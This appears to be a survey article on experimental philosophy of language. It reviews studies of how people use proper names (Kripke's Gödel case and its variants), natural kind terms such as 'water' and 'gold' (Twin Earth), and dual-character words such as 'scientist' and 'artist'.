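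Vignolo and Domaneschi had suggested that people answer "true" because they take Mary to mean the discoverer and to be mistaken about his name. That fits only the four students who wrote about the discoverer and used Schmidt's name. The 24 took Mary to mean the thief, so their answers need another explanation. They may have thought her claim true from her point of view. D'Agruma (2024), in *Social facts, circularity and causal-historical connections in experimental semantics*, cites later experiments with Italian, American and Chinese participants, in which most people who called a similar claim true or right meant that it was so from the speaker's point of view. If so, people who call a claim true are often not making that claim themselves, and Devitt and Porot's argument fails for stories with a speaker like Ivy or Mary. The biography task has a weakness too, because the narrator of Vignolo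 and Domaneschi's story calls the thief "Gödel" throughout, and participants may have copied the name.

### Letting people write for themselves

Two groups of researchers have studied usage more directly. One group, Domaneschi, Vignolo and Di Paola (2017), ran two experiments in *Testing the Causal Theory of Reference* and reported that the results supported the causal-historical theory for names of people and of places. Participants tended to keep to the semantic reference of people's names, but with place names they tended to go along with what the speaker had in mind. D'Agruma notes that participants in such studies completed sentences or answered questions by choosing from fixed options, so the experimenters still supplied the words.

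Devitt and Porot let participants write their own sentences. They recruited 256 people in the United States through an online marketplace, excluded 41 who failed an attention check, and gave each of the rest one question about one story. Their first story was a modified version of the one in which Tsu Ch'ung Chih steals the discovery he is known for. The usual vignettes include sentences like "Gödel was not the author of this theorem", which would make no sense if "Gödel" meant the author, so this wording presupposes that descriptivism is false. Devitt and Porot therefore used the name only once, to say what "a man" was called, and then wrote "that man" or "he". They also removed the character Ivy from the story.

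Some participants then answered the question "What is your opinion of Tsu Ch'ung Chih?" An answer that praised a great astronomer would mean the name referred to the discoverer, and one that condemned a thief would mean it referred to the man who took the credit. Of the 20 answers, 19 fitted the thief.

In their second story, about an empty name, Belgian schoolchildren learn that Ambiorix led the Gauls against the Romans and killed scores of legionaries single-handedly. Historians then discover that the leader known as Ambiorix never fought the Romans and that his friends made up the tales. Participants wrote what Belgian history books should now say about him. Devitt and Porot discarded eight answers that did not clearly fit either theory. The other 14 all treated Ambiorix as a real man the books had been wrong about.

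| Task | Tsu Ch'ung Chih | Ambiorix |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an answer | 95% | 100% |
| True or false: a sentence that is true if descriptivism is right | 95% | 67% |
| True or false: a sentence that is true if the causal-historical theory is right | 81% | 96% |
| Whom does the name refer to? | 80% | 92% |

*Share of answers inconsistent with descriptivism in Devitt and Porot's first experiment. Between 14 and 31 people answered each question.*

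The 67% came from the sentence "Ambiorix is a legendary person who did not really exist". Devitt and Porot suspected that the word "legendary" had confused people, since it can also be a compliment. When they shortened the sentence to "Ambiorix did not really exist", 81% of 32 new participants called it false.

A descriptivist could still explain these results by saying that participants, who knew about the theft from the story, may have attached a new description to the name, such as "the man who stole the discovery", and used the name for whoever fits it. Devitt and Porot thought this unlikely, because people don't usually change what a name means each time they learn something about its bearer. They tested the idea anyway by asking 27 new participants what they would say about Tsu Ch'ung Chih to someone from Hong Kong, who would associate the name only with the discovery. If participants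 had given the name a new meaning, more of them should have praised him to this listener. Of the 19 answers that were clear enough to classify, 89% fitted the thief.

The written answers are the best evidence that people use a name for the man it was attached to, but there are only 53 of them across the three writing tasks, all from Americans. A later experiment with a different measure supports the same conclusion. Domaneschi, D'Agruma and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-tracking evidence for the causal-historical theory of reference*, recorded participants' eye movements as well as their truth-value judgments, and the two kinds of data conflicted. They argue that the two methods cannot both be reliable, and that if eye movements are the more reliable measure, the experiment supports Kripke's theory.

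### Repeating the story

A vignette that says Gödel stole the proof and then asks whom John is talking about encourages the answer "the person who stole the proof". Participants could give this answer by repeating the narrator, without thinking about names. They may also be descriptivists who now associate the name with the theft. In *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, Toorman and Haukioja looked for a way to find out whether the vignettes measure reference.

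One study kept the vignettes but replaced the names with words for tools and games. Something seems to count as a chess set or a thermometer because of its rules or its function, and nobody needs to trace the word back to the first example. If the vignettes measure reference, people should therefore give few causal-historical answers about such words. In one vignette, students in Hong Kong hear only that an instrument called a "magnometer" measures magnetic fields, but the instruments actually measure the spectrum of light and can't measure magnetic fields. Participants judged whether it is true that a magnometer can be used to measure the spectrum of light. The supposed causal-historical answer is "true".

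In the first experiment, 105 British participants each read four vignettes. Asked a version of the original Gödel question, 57% gave the supposed causal-historical answer about a tool and 54% about a game, compared with 58% about Gödel in the original American study. Of the twelve such comparisons Toorman and Haukioja made altogether, only one showed a statistically significant difference between a name and a tool or game.

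The comparison with American results was weak because British participants might differ from Americans in their answers about names too. For the second experiment, Toorman and Haukioja therefore recruited 1,193 British people, gave each a single vignette, and included the original versions with names.

| Vignette and task | Name | Tool | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel: whom or what is John talking about? | 74% | 49% | 31% |
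| A race, shortened from the study of American and Chinese children | 75% | 61% | 71% |
| Tsu Ch'ung Chih: sentence true if descriptivism is right | 95% | 67% | 61% |
| Tsu Ch'ung Chih: sentence true if the causal-historical theory is right | 84% | 69% | 83% |
| Ambiorix: sentence true if descriptivism is right | 71% | 82% | 76% |
| Ambiorix: sentence true if the causal-historical theory is right | 86% | 96% | 79% |

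*Share of supposed causal-historical answers in Toorman and Haukioja's second experiment. Between 38 and 96 people answered each version.*

This time names did differ from tools and games on the Gödel question and on one of the sentences about Tsu Ch'ung Chih. The other eight comparisons showed no significant difference. Toorman and Haukioja stress that ten of the twelve tool and game versions still produced a clear majority of causal-historical answers. Averaged over the six rows, about 81% of answers about names were causal-historical, compared with 71% for tools and 67% for games. A theory that explains the answers about names by how names refer would have to explain why people give nearly as many causal-historical answers about a magnometer.

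One explanation is that the causal-historical theory is also true of tool and game words. Toorman and Haukioja tested this in a third experiment, with 103 participants. In one task, engineers build an instrument that measures magnetic fields as well as a magnometer does, but by a different mechanism. If "magnometer" refers to whatever shares the physical make-up of the first magnometers, the new instrument is not one. Across five such tasks, 60% to 98% of participants said that the new tool or game belonged to the same kind as the original. The lowest figure, for the magnometer, was not significantly above half. In further tasks, a word's original description differed from the one people now associate with it, and 64% to 96% of participants chose the current description.

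The third experiment excludes less than it seems to. Martí, in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, holds that "pencil" works like "tiger" and "gold". On her reading of Kripke and Putnam, speakers classify things by their similarity to samples, and things can be similar in function instead of inner structure. Someone who classifies this way would call the new instrument a magnometer because it does what the samples do, and could also accept that magnometers measure light if the samples turned out to do that. So the causal-historical answers about tools might be genuine. Even then, as Toorman and Haukioja point out, the vignettes would not be evidence of anything specific to names.

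Ding and Liu, whose experiments D'Agruma discusses, raise a different challenge. They suggest that "the discoverer of the theorem" can mean the person everyone *believes* discovered it. The thief fits that description, so a participant who chooses him could still be a descriptivist. When Ding and Liu told people in mainland China only that Gödel had proved the theorem, 84% said they thought of him as the person "widely believed" to have done so, and 16% as the person who really had. D'Agruma replies that this description is either circular or relies on the causal-historical chain it was supposed to replace. People's beliefs about the discoverer are beliefs about the thief only because they have passed on the name "Gödel", which already refers to him.

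### Which findings about names remain

Toorman and Haukioja's controls undermine the inference from causal-historical answers to a causal-historical theory of names. If a similar majority gives causal-historical answers for words that nobody thinks work as Kripke says names do, then a Western majority for the thief is weak support for his theory. The controls don't support descriptivism either, and they don't explain why people answer as they do. Toorman and Haukioja say the cause could be repetition, participants' own associations with the word, or something else.

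These experiments also do not refute the cultural difference in answers to the Gödel question, because their controls used only British participants. The larger study of Mandarin speakers, which had similar controls, found the difference too. It is unclear what exactly differs between cultures. It may be whose intentions people consider, how they read a description, or how closely they follow the narrator. Devitt and Porot predicted that people's *use* of names would be the same across cultures, but they tested only Americans.

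The evidence about empty names is weaker than it looked. On the Ambiorix story, participants gave about as many causal-historical answers for tools and games as for the name. This may be because the story states that there was a leader known as Ambiorix and describes his personality. Participants who say he existed are agreeing with what they read, so it is hard to tell whether they would still say so if the story left the matter open.

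The gap between names and other words in the stories of stolen credit is the finding most likely to meet all three objections. On the sentence that is true if descriptivism is right, 95% of British participants gave the causal-historical answer about Tsu Ch'ung Chih, compared with 67% for the tool and 61% for the game. Participants could repeat the narrator in all three versions, so that can't explain the gap. Speaker's reference can't explain it either, because the vignette has no speaker like John or Ivy whose intentions people might consider, and participants judged a sentence about the man without giving an opinion about his name. So people seem to resist moving a name to whoever fits the description, and to do so more than with other words. But this result comes from one sentence about one story, with 42 to 46 people reading each version, and the companion sentence showed no significant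 difference.

The written answers support the same conclusion, and the first two objections do not apply to them. The third still does, because Toorman and Haukioja did not repeat the writing task with tool words. But Devitt and Porter found both descriptive and causal-historical elements in the usage of an animal word (*Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, 2021), which is one reason to think that the task does not simply produce causal-historical answers.

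Heck thinks Kripke's argument never depended on a count of answers. Suppose a teacher tells John on Monday that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and over the week adds that he was Austrian and studied in Vienna. The following Monday she announces that someone else proved the theorem. If "Gödel" meant "whoever proved the theorem" to John, her announcement would sound contradictory to him. People in real cases like this accept that they were misinformed and go on using the name for the same man. Heck gives no figures for how often they do, but a study could easily ask participants whether the teacher had contradicted herself.

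## Do people classify by appearance or by inner nature?

If the causal-historical theory is right, "gold" has always applied to whatever shares the inner make-up of the first samples, even when nobody could check. Putnam imagined a piece of metal that nobody in Archimedes' day could have told apart from gold, though a modern chemist easily could. Archimedes would have called it gold, but Putnam thought this would have been a mistake, because the Greek word for gold had never applied to it.

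### Twin Earth

Putnam's best-known case is about a planet called Twin Earth. It is like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is a compound he called XYZ instead of H2O. XYZ is clear and tasteless, it quenches thirst, and only a chemist could tell it from H2O. Putnam concluded that Twin Earth has no water, but anyone who takes "water" to mean "the clear, drinkable liquid in rivers and lakes" has to say that it does.

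Putnam thought the idea that natural kinds have a hidden nature followed from the way ordinary people use the words (Miller 2007, *Under Pressure from the Empirical Data*). Most philosophers agreed with his verdict, and many wrote as if everybody did. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, quote descriptions of it as "the standard intuition" and "our intuition", and Korman's remark about people who report not having it: "it is hard to know what to do with such people." Cummins suspected that dissenters "are simply not invited to the games", that is, left out of the discussion.

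The dissenters matter if speakers' habits determine how a word refers, as Cohnitz and Haukioja argue in *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*. They compare "bachelor" with "gold". Suppose scientists found that almost all bachelors share a brain feature that a few married women also have. Nobody would start calling those women bachelors. But if a greenish metal turned out to have the atomic number of nearly all known gold, they think people would accept it as gold. On this view, "water" refers in the way Putnam described only if speakers are similarly ready to correct their use of the word when they learn more chemistry, and experiments can test whether they are.

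### What people call water

*Water Is Not H2O* (Malt, 1994) reports four experiments with 159 undergraduates. Some estimated the H2O content of various liquids, putting tea at 91% and salt water at 83%, though people call salt water "water" and don't call tea that. They also thought that most of the liquids not called "water" were mainly H2O. How good an example of water a liquid seemed depended more on its importance in human life than on its share of H2O.

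Abbott replied that people may think of coffee as water and still call it "coffee", because coffee has its own name and they care about the difference. On this view, Malt had measured which name people find useful, not what they think the liquid is.

Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, repeated the experiments in Italy and added chemists, the people most likely to classify liquids by composition. On average, chemists estimated that liquids called water were 96% H2O and that other liquids were 68%, while laypeople estimated 69% and 51%. The other liquids actually averaged about 76%, so even chemists who know that a drink is mostly H2O call it something else. Laypeople's ratings of how typical a water was were unrelated to estimates of its H2O content. Among chemists, those estimates raised the share of the variation in typicality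 that the researchers could explain only from 65% to 67%. Composition mattered more to chemists in a task about which sentences containing "water" sounded acceptable.

An early step in the same study gives Abbott's reply some support. When asked to guess an unusual type of water, 4 of 17 Italians suggested white spirit, which contains no water but has the Italian word for water in its name, *acquaragia*. When asked for something similar to water but not called water, 6 of 15 said the sea and 5 said rain. These answers follow what things are called more closely than any belief about what they are.

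The share of H2O in a liquid therefore does not determine whether people call it water. But Putnam asked whether people would still count a liquid as water after learning that it contains no H2O, which is a different question.

### Cats controlled from Mars

Putnam also imagined scientists discovering that all cats are robots controlled from Mars. He thought people would go on calling them cats, and would be right to. Kripke imagined learning that gold looks yellow only because of an optical illusion and is really blue. He doubted that any newspaper would announce that gold does not exist.

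Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1994), in *On the Psychological Basis for Rigid Designation*, gave stories like these to 37 students in London, using the words "cat", "water", "tiger", "gold", "bronze", "lemon" and "oak". In one version, a vet finds that a pet cat called Tibby is a robot, while other cats are ordinary mammals. In another, scientists find that all cats are robots, Tibby included. The causal-historical theory implies that Tibby is not a cat in the first version, because she lacks the inner nature of cats, but is a cat in the second, where people were wrong about cats.

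The students marked sentences true or false. Averaged over the seven words, they mostly agreed with Putnam when the whole kind turned out to be different. They accepted sentences like "Cats do not exist" 10% of the time, and sentences like "Tibby is not a cat, though she is a robot controlled from Mars" 23% of the time. Their answers were less clear-cut when only Tibby was a robot. They accepted that she was not a cat 64% of the time, but also accepted "Tibby is a cat, though we were wrong about her being a mammal" 51% of the time.

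Those two figures add up to more than 100%, so some students must have accepted both sentences. Overall, students judged both sentences true or both false in 20% of cases, and in 15% when all the cats were robots. Braisby and colleagues concluded that the sense of these words varies with context, so "cat" can change meaning from one sentence to the next. They argued this at greater length in a 1996 journal article.

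Some of these contradictions are probably slips. In a third story, scientists find that cats cannot miaow, because parasites in their fur make the noise. That discovery should not change anyone's concept of a cat, but students still gave matching verdicts to opposite sentences about 9% of the time. The wording may have confused them, since "not a cat, though she is a robot" sounds odd. The rate was 6 to 11 percentage points higher for the discoveries about inner nature. That is some evidence of shifting meanings, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

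### Invented kinds and second thoughts

Another difficulty with familiar words is that participants may not accept the story they are asked to judge. In a pilot for their 2009 study, Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja told participants that the liquid in lakes and rivers had turned out to be XYZ, and the answers showed no clear pattern. According to Cohnitz and Haukioja, interviews afterwards showed that this was because many participants rejected the story, and the best explanation they could find for it was that the scientists had lost their minds. The reluctant participants had no trouble once the experimenters explicitly told them to treat the improbable story as true.

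For the main study, the researchers invented kinds that nobody had beliefs about and told each story in two stages. Participants first read about new samples that looked like samples of a known kind and either shared their underlying nature or did not, then judged whether the new samples belonged to the kind. Next, they learned that scientists had been wrong about the old samples, so new samples that had seemed to differ in nature from the old ones were really the same, or the reverse. Most participants revised their answers accordingly, showing the willingness to correct themselves that Putnam's theory requires.

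Researchers disagree about how much this supports the theory. Haukioja, who worked on the study, and Cohnitz call the results inconclusive because the answers still divided between the two theories. *Fake gnus!* (2021), which argues against the idea that natural kind words have two meanings, counts the same study as evidence for the causal-historical theory. Invented words also make the results harder to interpret. Participants had learned the word a few minutes earlier, so a changed answer might show that they were still working out what it meant.

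Genone and Lombrozo (2012), in *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference*, looked at whether the mixed answers came from a mix of pure descriptivists and pure causal theorists. Their participants judged whether two speakers were using a word, such as the name of an invented disease called "tyleritis", for the same thing. The same individuals relied on both descriptions and causal facts, so the sample was not simply made up of these two groups. The results were much the same for natural kinds and for nominal kinds, which people define by convention. *Fake gnus!* objects that the experiment tested how speakers find out which kind a word refers to, not what makes the word refer to it.

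### Water in one sense

If one person uses both criteria, there is more than one way to describe the word's meaning. Genone and Lombrozo suggest a hybrid view, on which a word has one meaning that draws on both descriptions and causal history. On the ambiguity view, a natural kind word has two meanings, one set by appearance and one by inner nature. Miller proposed a version of the ambiguity view in 2007. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon later defended another in *Ambiguous Reference*, partly with experiments on an imaginary animal, the catoblepas. They think the conversational setting determines which meaning a speaker has in mind.

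Tobia and colleagues compared the ambiguity view with its rivals by including an answer that expressed it. They recruited 600 people online, and each read about a substance or animal on Twin Earth that differed in inner nature from gold, tigers or water. In half of the stories it looked and behaved like the familiar kind, and in the other half it did not. For water, the choices were "is water", "is not water" and a statement that there is a sense in which the liquid is water, but "ultimately, if you think about what it really means to be water", there is a sense in which it is not truly water at all. The table covers the 391 people who passed two comprehension checks.

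| | In one sense yes, in another no | Is a member | Is not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, same appearance | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger, same appearance | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water, same appearance | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Gold, different appearance | 19% | 11% | 69% |
| Tiger, different appearance | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Water, different appearance | 15% | 4% | 81% |

*Answers in the first experiment by Tobia and colleagues.*

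The longer statement was the most popular choice whenever the appearance matched, and only about a quarter of participants gave Putnam's plain "not water" about the liquid. The table clearly shows that appearance matters to people, but it is weaker evidence that the words have two meanings. Between 15% and 25% of participants also chose the longer statement about things that shared neither the appearance nor the inner nature of the kind, which are not members in any sense on the ambiguity view. Some probably chose it because it sounded the most careful. The statement also concedes that the liquid is water in a sense but denies that it "ultimately" is, so someone who agreed with Putnam could choose it to acknowledge the resemblance. Participants were not offered the reverse, that the liquid is ultimately water despite its chemistry.

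In a second experiment, 182 people rated their agreement with each half of the statement separately, on a scale from 1 to 7. When the appearance matched, the average was 4.73 for the claim that there is a sense in which the thing belongs to the kind and 4.39 for the claim that there is a sense in which it does not. Both averages are slightly above the midpoint of 4. Tobia and colleagues call this moderate agreement and say that strong agreement with both claims would have been better evidence.

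The researchers also expected the setting to affect whether people classified by appearance or by inner nature. In their third experiment, 456 people rated how far they agreed that a Twin Earth substance or animal was water, gold or a tiger. Some read that a university science department had to supply it to students for practical tests. Others read that a town required approval before anyone used it for certain purposes, such as filling a home pool. Agreement was higher in the legal setting than in the scientific one, though the setting explained only about 4% of the variation in ratings.

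Participants could have responded this way even if "water" has only one meaning. A town that regulates pools of water presumably cares about drowning, and people can drown in XYZ too, so participants may have thought the rule ought to cover XYZ, whatever "water" strictly means.

Tobia and colleagues then replaced Twin Earth with a story about laboratory salmon whose modified genes make them grow all year round. They gave it to 150 people online and to 193 graduate students, mostly at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. Both groups were more willing to call the fish salmon at a farmers' market than in a laboratory, and the two groups answered similarly, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the effect of setting. But the story included a laboratory report that the difference was "immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification". Participants who went by genes in the laboratory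 and by appearance at the market were following that report.

### Mistakes, degrees and translations

Cohnitz and Haukioja suspect that some people who call XYZ water are making a mistake. One of them remembers doing so as a first-year student. He soon decided that XYZ was not water, and felt that he was correcting an error rather than choosing a different meaning. They say the experience is common among their students and colleagues. If he had taken part in an experiment just before he changed his mind, his answer would have counted against Putnam. They do not claim that such mistakes explain all the variation, and a memory is weak evidence, but an experiment that records only first reactions cannot rule out that some answers are mistakes of this kind.

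*Reports from Twin Earth* (Haukioja, Nyqvist and Jylkkä 2020) describes three experiments whose results don't fully support either Putnam or his critics. Ordinary speakers treated both appearance and underlying nature as central, which supports Tobia and colleagues against the standard view. But their judgments came in degrees, in proportion to how closely the new samples resembled familiar ones. Graded judgments fit a hybrid view, on which a sample can partly meet a single standard. Someone who thinks the word has two meanings would have to add that at least one of them also comes in degrees.

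*Reports from Twin Earth* concluded that appearance was central, but a later study, *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023), weakens that case. Its 600 online participants read about newly discovered samples that looked just like a familiar kind but had a different deep structure, such as a water-like liquid that is not H2O. Using three different sets of questions, the study found no confirmation of the ambiguity view, and the answers were consistent with inner nature being the only criterion for membership. This result is close to what Putnam assumed, and it conflicts with the most direct reading of both earlier sets of experiments. The conflict makes it hard to believe that people have a firm second meaning for these terms, since such a meaning should show up however the experimenter asks.

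Martí objected that the experiments on names collected opinions about words instead of observing their use. Devitt and Porter, in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, raise the same objection to many of the kind-term experiments that led people to propose ambiguity and hybrid views.

*Fake gnus!* argues against the ambiguity view using a test that Kripke proposed. The English word "bank" has two unrelated meanings, so other languages should have separate words for them. If "water" were ambiguous between appearance and inner nature, some language should likewise have one ordinary word for anything watery and another for whatever shares the inner nature of the liquid on Earth. The test works less well for a word like "book", which can mean either a bound stack of paper or the text printed in it, because the French *livre* and the German *Buch* have both meanings too. Tobia and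 colleagues suggest that natural kind words may be ambiguous in this way, with two closely related meanings that follow the same pattern from word to word. If so, it would not be surprising for every language to use a single word for both meanings.

Answers vary somewhat between populations, but a country's answers to one story are a poor guide to its answers to another. Mazzuca and colleagues describe a study of ten countries by Machery and others, which used one story about lemons that become something like oranges after an explosion and another about a new liquid indistinguishable from water. Indian and Indonesian participants classified by inner nature more often than Americans did for the lemons, but less often for the liquid. People with more education relied more on inner nature, especially for the liquid, so some answers that experimenters interpret as views about words may instead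 reflect what people remember from school chemistry. On the Twin Earth story, the large study of Mandarin speakers found no robust difference from English speakers.

### What the views predict about "jade"

"Water" in the Twin Earth story is not quite a split word, because people on Earth attached it to one liquid and only later came across another that looked the same. Europeans were already calling two minerals "jade" when Damour told them apart. Someone who classifies strictly by inner nature can say at once that XYZ is not water, but has to decide which mineral's inner nature counts before saying whether jadeite is jade. So even if the 2023 result holds up, it leaves open what people say about a split word.

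On the ambiguity view, "jade" has one sense set by appearance and another set by inner nature. Nephrite and jadeite are both jade in the first sense. In the second, at most one of them is, and perhaps neither if the samples first called jade were a mixture. People should therefore agree firmly with both "In one sense, nephrite and jadeite are both jade" and "In another sense, they can't both be jade". They should lean towards the first sentence at a jeweller's counter and towards the second in a mineralogy class.

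On the hybrid view, people make a single judgement about whether each stone is jade, and that judgement may be a matter of degree. Nephrite and jadeite look alike and people have long called both jade, so the view predicts that both will count as jade. Green glass should count less, because it has the colour but no history of being called jade. The view also predicts that people will be little inclined to agree that only one of the two stones is really jade.

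Plain indeterminacy is the possibility that the word's past use never settled the matter, as Waismann's idea of open texture allows. People asked about jadeite would then disagree with each other or be swayed by how the question was worded, and many would be happy to let a mineralogist decide. If they later changed their minds, they would be settling an open question, and would not think they had been wrong before.

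Tobia and colleagues found effects of setting three times, but each of these views can explain them. An ambiguity theorist says that the setting selects a meaning. A hybrid theorist can say that it changes how much each feature counts, just as orange juice may be called healthy in a conversation about vitamins but not in one about sugar. And if nothing has settled whether the word applies, it is no surprise that a hint about laboratories or town rules makes a difference.

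Contradictory answers are more informative, but only if people hold both halves firmly. Tobia and colleagues propose a control using a man who is 5 feet 11 inches, a borderline case of "tall", which nobody thinks has two meanings here. If people also say that he is tall in one sense but not in another, then agreeing that XYZ is water in one sense but not in another may mean only that it is borderline water. Until someone runs that comparison, average ratings of 4.73 and 4.39 fit a borderline case about as well as an ambiguity.

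## How can someone be a scientist in one sense and not in another?

Tobia, Newman and Knobe asked people whether the liquid on Twin Earth is water in one sense but ultimately not truly water. Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman had used the same kind of sentence in 2013 to study words for people and activities, including "scientist", "artist" and "friend". With these words, the contrast is between what a person does and the value that doing it is supposed to serve.

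Knobe, Prasada and Newman proposed that words like "scientist" express dual character concepts, which have two sets of criteria, one descriptive and one about a value. The descriptive criteria for a scientist include conducting experiments, analysing data and writing papers. The value is the pursuit of empirical knowledge. Doing what scientists do is normally a way of pursuing that knowledge, and someone like Marie Curie meets both sets of criteria. Phillips and Plunkett (2023), in *Are there really any dual-character concepts?*, describe two people who are each a scientist by only one set. One does all the work of a scientist, but only for money and fame. The other cares deeply about empirical knowledge but hasn't yet learned to do the work.

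### The test sentences

The 2013 experiments began with the adjectives "good" and "true". People speak of a good artist, meaning a skilled one, and also of a true artist, meaning one devoted to what art is for. "A good bus driver" sounds as natural as "a good artist", but "a true bus driver" sounds odd. A brusque driver who doesn't care about the passengers may be a bad bus driver, but is still fully a bus driver. The experiments used words like "bus driver" as controls.

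Guo, Dweck and Markman (2021), in *Gender Categories as Dual-Character Concepts?*, repeated the 2013 experiments with samples four to five times as large. In the first experiment, 161 people rated sentences containing 20 candidate dual-character words and 20 control words, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). They rated the two groups of words as equally natural with "good", but the candidates as much more natural with "true". The gap between a word's "good" and "true" ratings was 1.68 points larger for the controls.

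The second experiment kept only the ten words from each group that had best fitted the prediction. The candidates included "artist", "criminal", "love" and "theory", and the controls included "cashier", "chair", "uncle" and "stroller". Participants read, for example, that someone is clearly an artist in one sense but, considering what it really means to be an artist, is not truly one in another sense. They also read the reverse, about someone who clearly isn't an artist in one sense but ultimately is. The 147 participants rated these sentences an average of 1.24 points more natural with the candidate words than with the controls.

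The third experiment used vignettes, because a sentence can sound natural without being true of anyone. George runs experiments for a company and analyses the data, but has no interest in finding the correct answers. Laura fills prescriptions at a pharmacy and warns customers about dangerous combinations of drugs, but has no interest in medicine or in helping people get well. A third story describes a striped animal in a zoo whose DNA turns out to be that of a donkey. In George's case, participants rated how true it was that "there is a sense in which this person is a scientist", and then how true it was that "ultimately", given what it really means to be a scientist, he is not truly one.

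| Type of word | Example | "There is a sense in which..." | "Ultimately... not truly..." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual character | George, "scientist" | just above the midpoint | just above the midpoint |
| Control | Laura, "pharmacist" | high | low |
| Natural kind | The zoo animal, "zebra" | low | high |

*Average ratings for each type of word in the 2013 vignette experiment, with one example of each.*

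The comparison between the first two rows is the strongest part of the design. Neither George nor Laura cares about the purpose of the job, but the pattern appeared for words like "scientist" and not for words like "pharmacist", so indifference alone doesn't produce it. The third row is harder to reconcile with the later Twin Earth experiments, where participants given the same pair of sentences about gold, tigers and water mildly agreed with both.

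### Bad tables of contents

Mild agreement with both sentences might only mean that a case is borderline, as it can with "tall". Phillips and Plunkett ran something close to a test of this with the 20 control words, which are supposed to have only one set of criteria. They wrote stories about things that met some of a word's criteria and failed others. In one story, a woman translates a collection of essays from Chinese, which she reads badly. Her table of contents mistranslates titles, puts them in the wrong order and gives the wrong page numbers.

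The researchers asked 100 people to rate their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. Across the new stories, average agreement was 55 for the claim that there is a sense in which the word applies and 62 for the claim that ultimately it does not. Both averages were significantly above the midpoint. For the original control stories, people again agreed with the first claim only. So people respond to a botched table of contents much as they respond to a cynical scientist, though nobody had proposed that "table of contents" has a second set of criteria.

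Defenders of dual character concepts have said that control words can apply to someone in one sense and not in another only in highly abnormal situations. Phillips and Plunkett reply that the case of a researcher who doesn't care about the correct answers is no more normal.

A second study did the reverse, with candidate words and new stories. In one story, Darryl is on deployment with the United States military, but he takes criticism badly, has a poor sense of direction and picks fights with other soldiers. For such stories, participants agreed strongly that the word applied and rejected the claim that it did not, although they rated the people and things described as "atypical" and "non-ideal".

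A defender can answer that the standard Darryl fails is irrelevant, since a difficult colleague can still be a true soldier. Phillips and Plunkett accept that they may have missed the relevant value. But a soldier's work could serve loyalty, bravery, self-sacrifice or even self-reliance, and they complain that existing theories do not specify which belongs to the concept.

They also found that individual candidate words typically do not produce agreement with both sentences. Averaging over the words had hidden this. Suppose five words score 6 on the first sentence and 3 on the second, and five others score 3 and 6. Each sentence then averages 4.5 on a seven-point scale, above the midpoint of 4, though no single word produced agreement with both. Averaging over participants can mislead in the same way if some people firmly accept only the first sentence and others only the second. The published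 pattern is therefore weak evidence that any one person thinks of George as both a scientist and not a scientist.

### "True", "technically" or neither

Words such as "ultimately" and "really" in the second test sentence may direct people to the value. The linguist George Lakoff noticed in the 1970s that short qualifying phrases can direct attention to one part of a word's meaning. Guo and colleagues give the example "Technically, Richard Nixon is a Quaker." Nixon was officially a Quaker but did not share the Quakers' pacifism, and "technically" directs attention to his membership alone. "True" directs attention to the value instead, though it can also simply mean genuine, as in "a true Picasso".

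In one of the 2013 vignettes, Greg makes his living from paintings that hang in galleries and museums, but he cares nothing for beauty or originality and copies whatever is in fashion. Nadia, a character invented here for comparison, spends every evening trying to paint something original, but has never finished a picture and can't yet draw. If "artist" has two sets of criteria, people should answer as follows.

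| Question | Greg | Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person technically an artist? | Yes | No |
| Is this person truly an artist? | No | Yes |
| Is this person an artist? | Depends on the context | Depends on the context |

*Answers predicted by the two-criteria view.*

Phillips and Plunkett's third study tested the last row with the ten original stories about candidate words and another 100 participants. They used the plain sentences "Greg is an artist" and "Greg is not an artist". In one version, artists gossiping in a café ask whether Greg counts as an artist. In the other, tax attorneys at a firm need to know whether to give Greg's case to the colleague who handles artists and musicians. The description of Greg was the same in both versions, but the context changed whether people gave the dual character pattern.

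So when a question doesn't include "true" or "technically", people have to work out from the situation which criteria the speaker has in mind. If an experimenter doesn't describe a situation, participants have to imagine one, and two people who answer differently may have imagined different situations. The evidence for "true" comes from ratings in the 2013 experiments and their replication, but the evidence for "technically" comes only from Lakoff's observations about English.

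### A concept, two meanings or a commitment

Knobe, Prasada and Newman explain the pattern by proposing a single concept that has both a value and concrete features, which are ways of realising that value. In their last experiment, they made up concepts with this structure to test whether people treated them like familiar ones.

Sarah-Jane Leslie instead attributes the pattern to two senses of the word. Her 2015 paper, *Hillary Clinton Is the Only Man in the Obama Administration*, opens with the remark in its title, which an acquaintance made in 2010. The acquaintance knew who in the administration was male, and was insulting the men as weak and ineffectual. The sentence doesn't contain the word "true", but listeners understand "man" in a sense set by ideals about how men should behave. Leslie uses this sense to explain why a crying boy does not refute sentences such as "Boys don't cry".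 Two senses related in this way are hard to distinguish from one concept with two related criteria, since both views predict the same answers to the test sentences.

Evidence from other languages might help decide between the two views, as in Kripke's test for whether "water" is ambiguous. Keiser argues that French and Spanish mark the difference, and that this supports an account with two related senses over its rivals. Her argument would be stronger if speakers could not mark control words in the same way. If they can, the marking might only signal that something is a poor example of its kind.

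Guillermo Del Pinal and Kevin Reuter tested a third explanation in *Dual Character Concepts in Social Cognition* (2017). They propose that the second set of criteria represents a commitment to the idealised basic function of a social role. Their first experiment supported this and showed that background information can change which function people associate with a role. Their second indicated that the commitment has to be to the function as an end in itself, which differs from a theory based on the value alone. Suppose a chemist makes important discoveries but would give up research for a better-paid job. Her work contributes to empirical knowledge, but she is not committed to it for its own sake, so on their view people should hesitate to call her truly a scientist.

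The commitment view fits George and Greg well, because in both stories the man doesn't care about the purpose of his work. Darryl can also be a true soldier on this view, since his story doesn't mention any lack of commitment. But "love" and "theory" were also among the ten clearest examples in 2013, and a theory can't be committed to anything. Either those words need a different explanation, or commitment is a special case of something more general.

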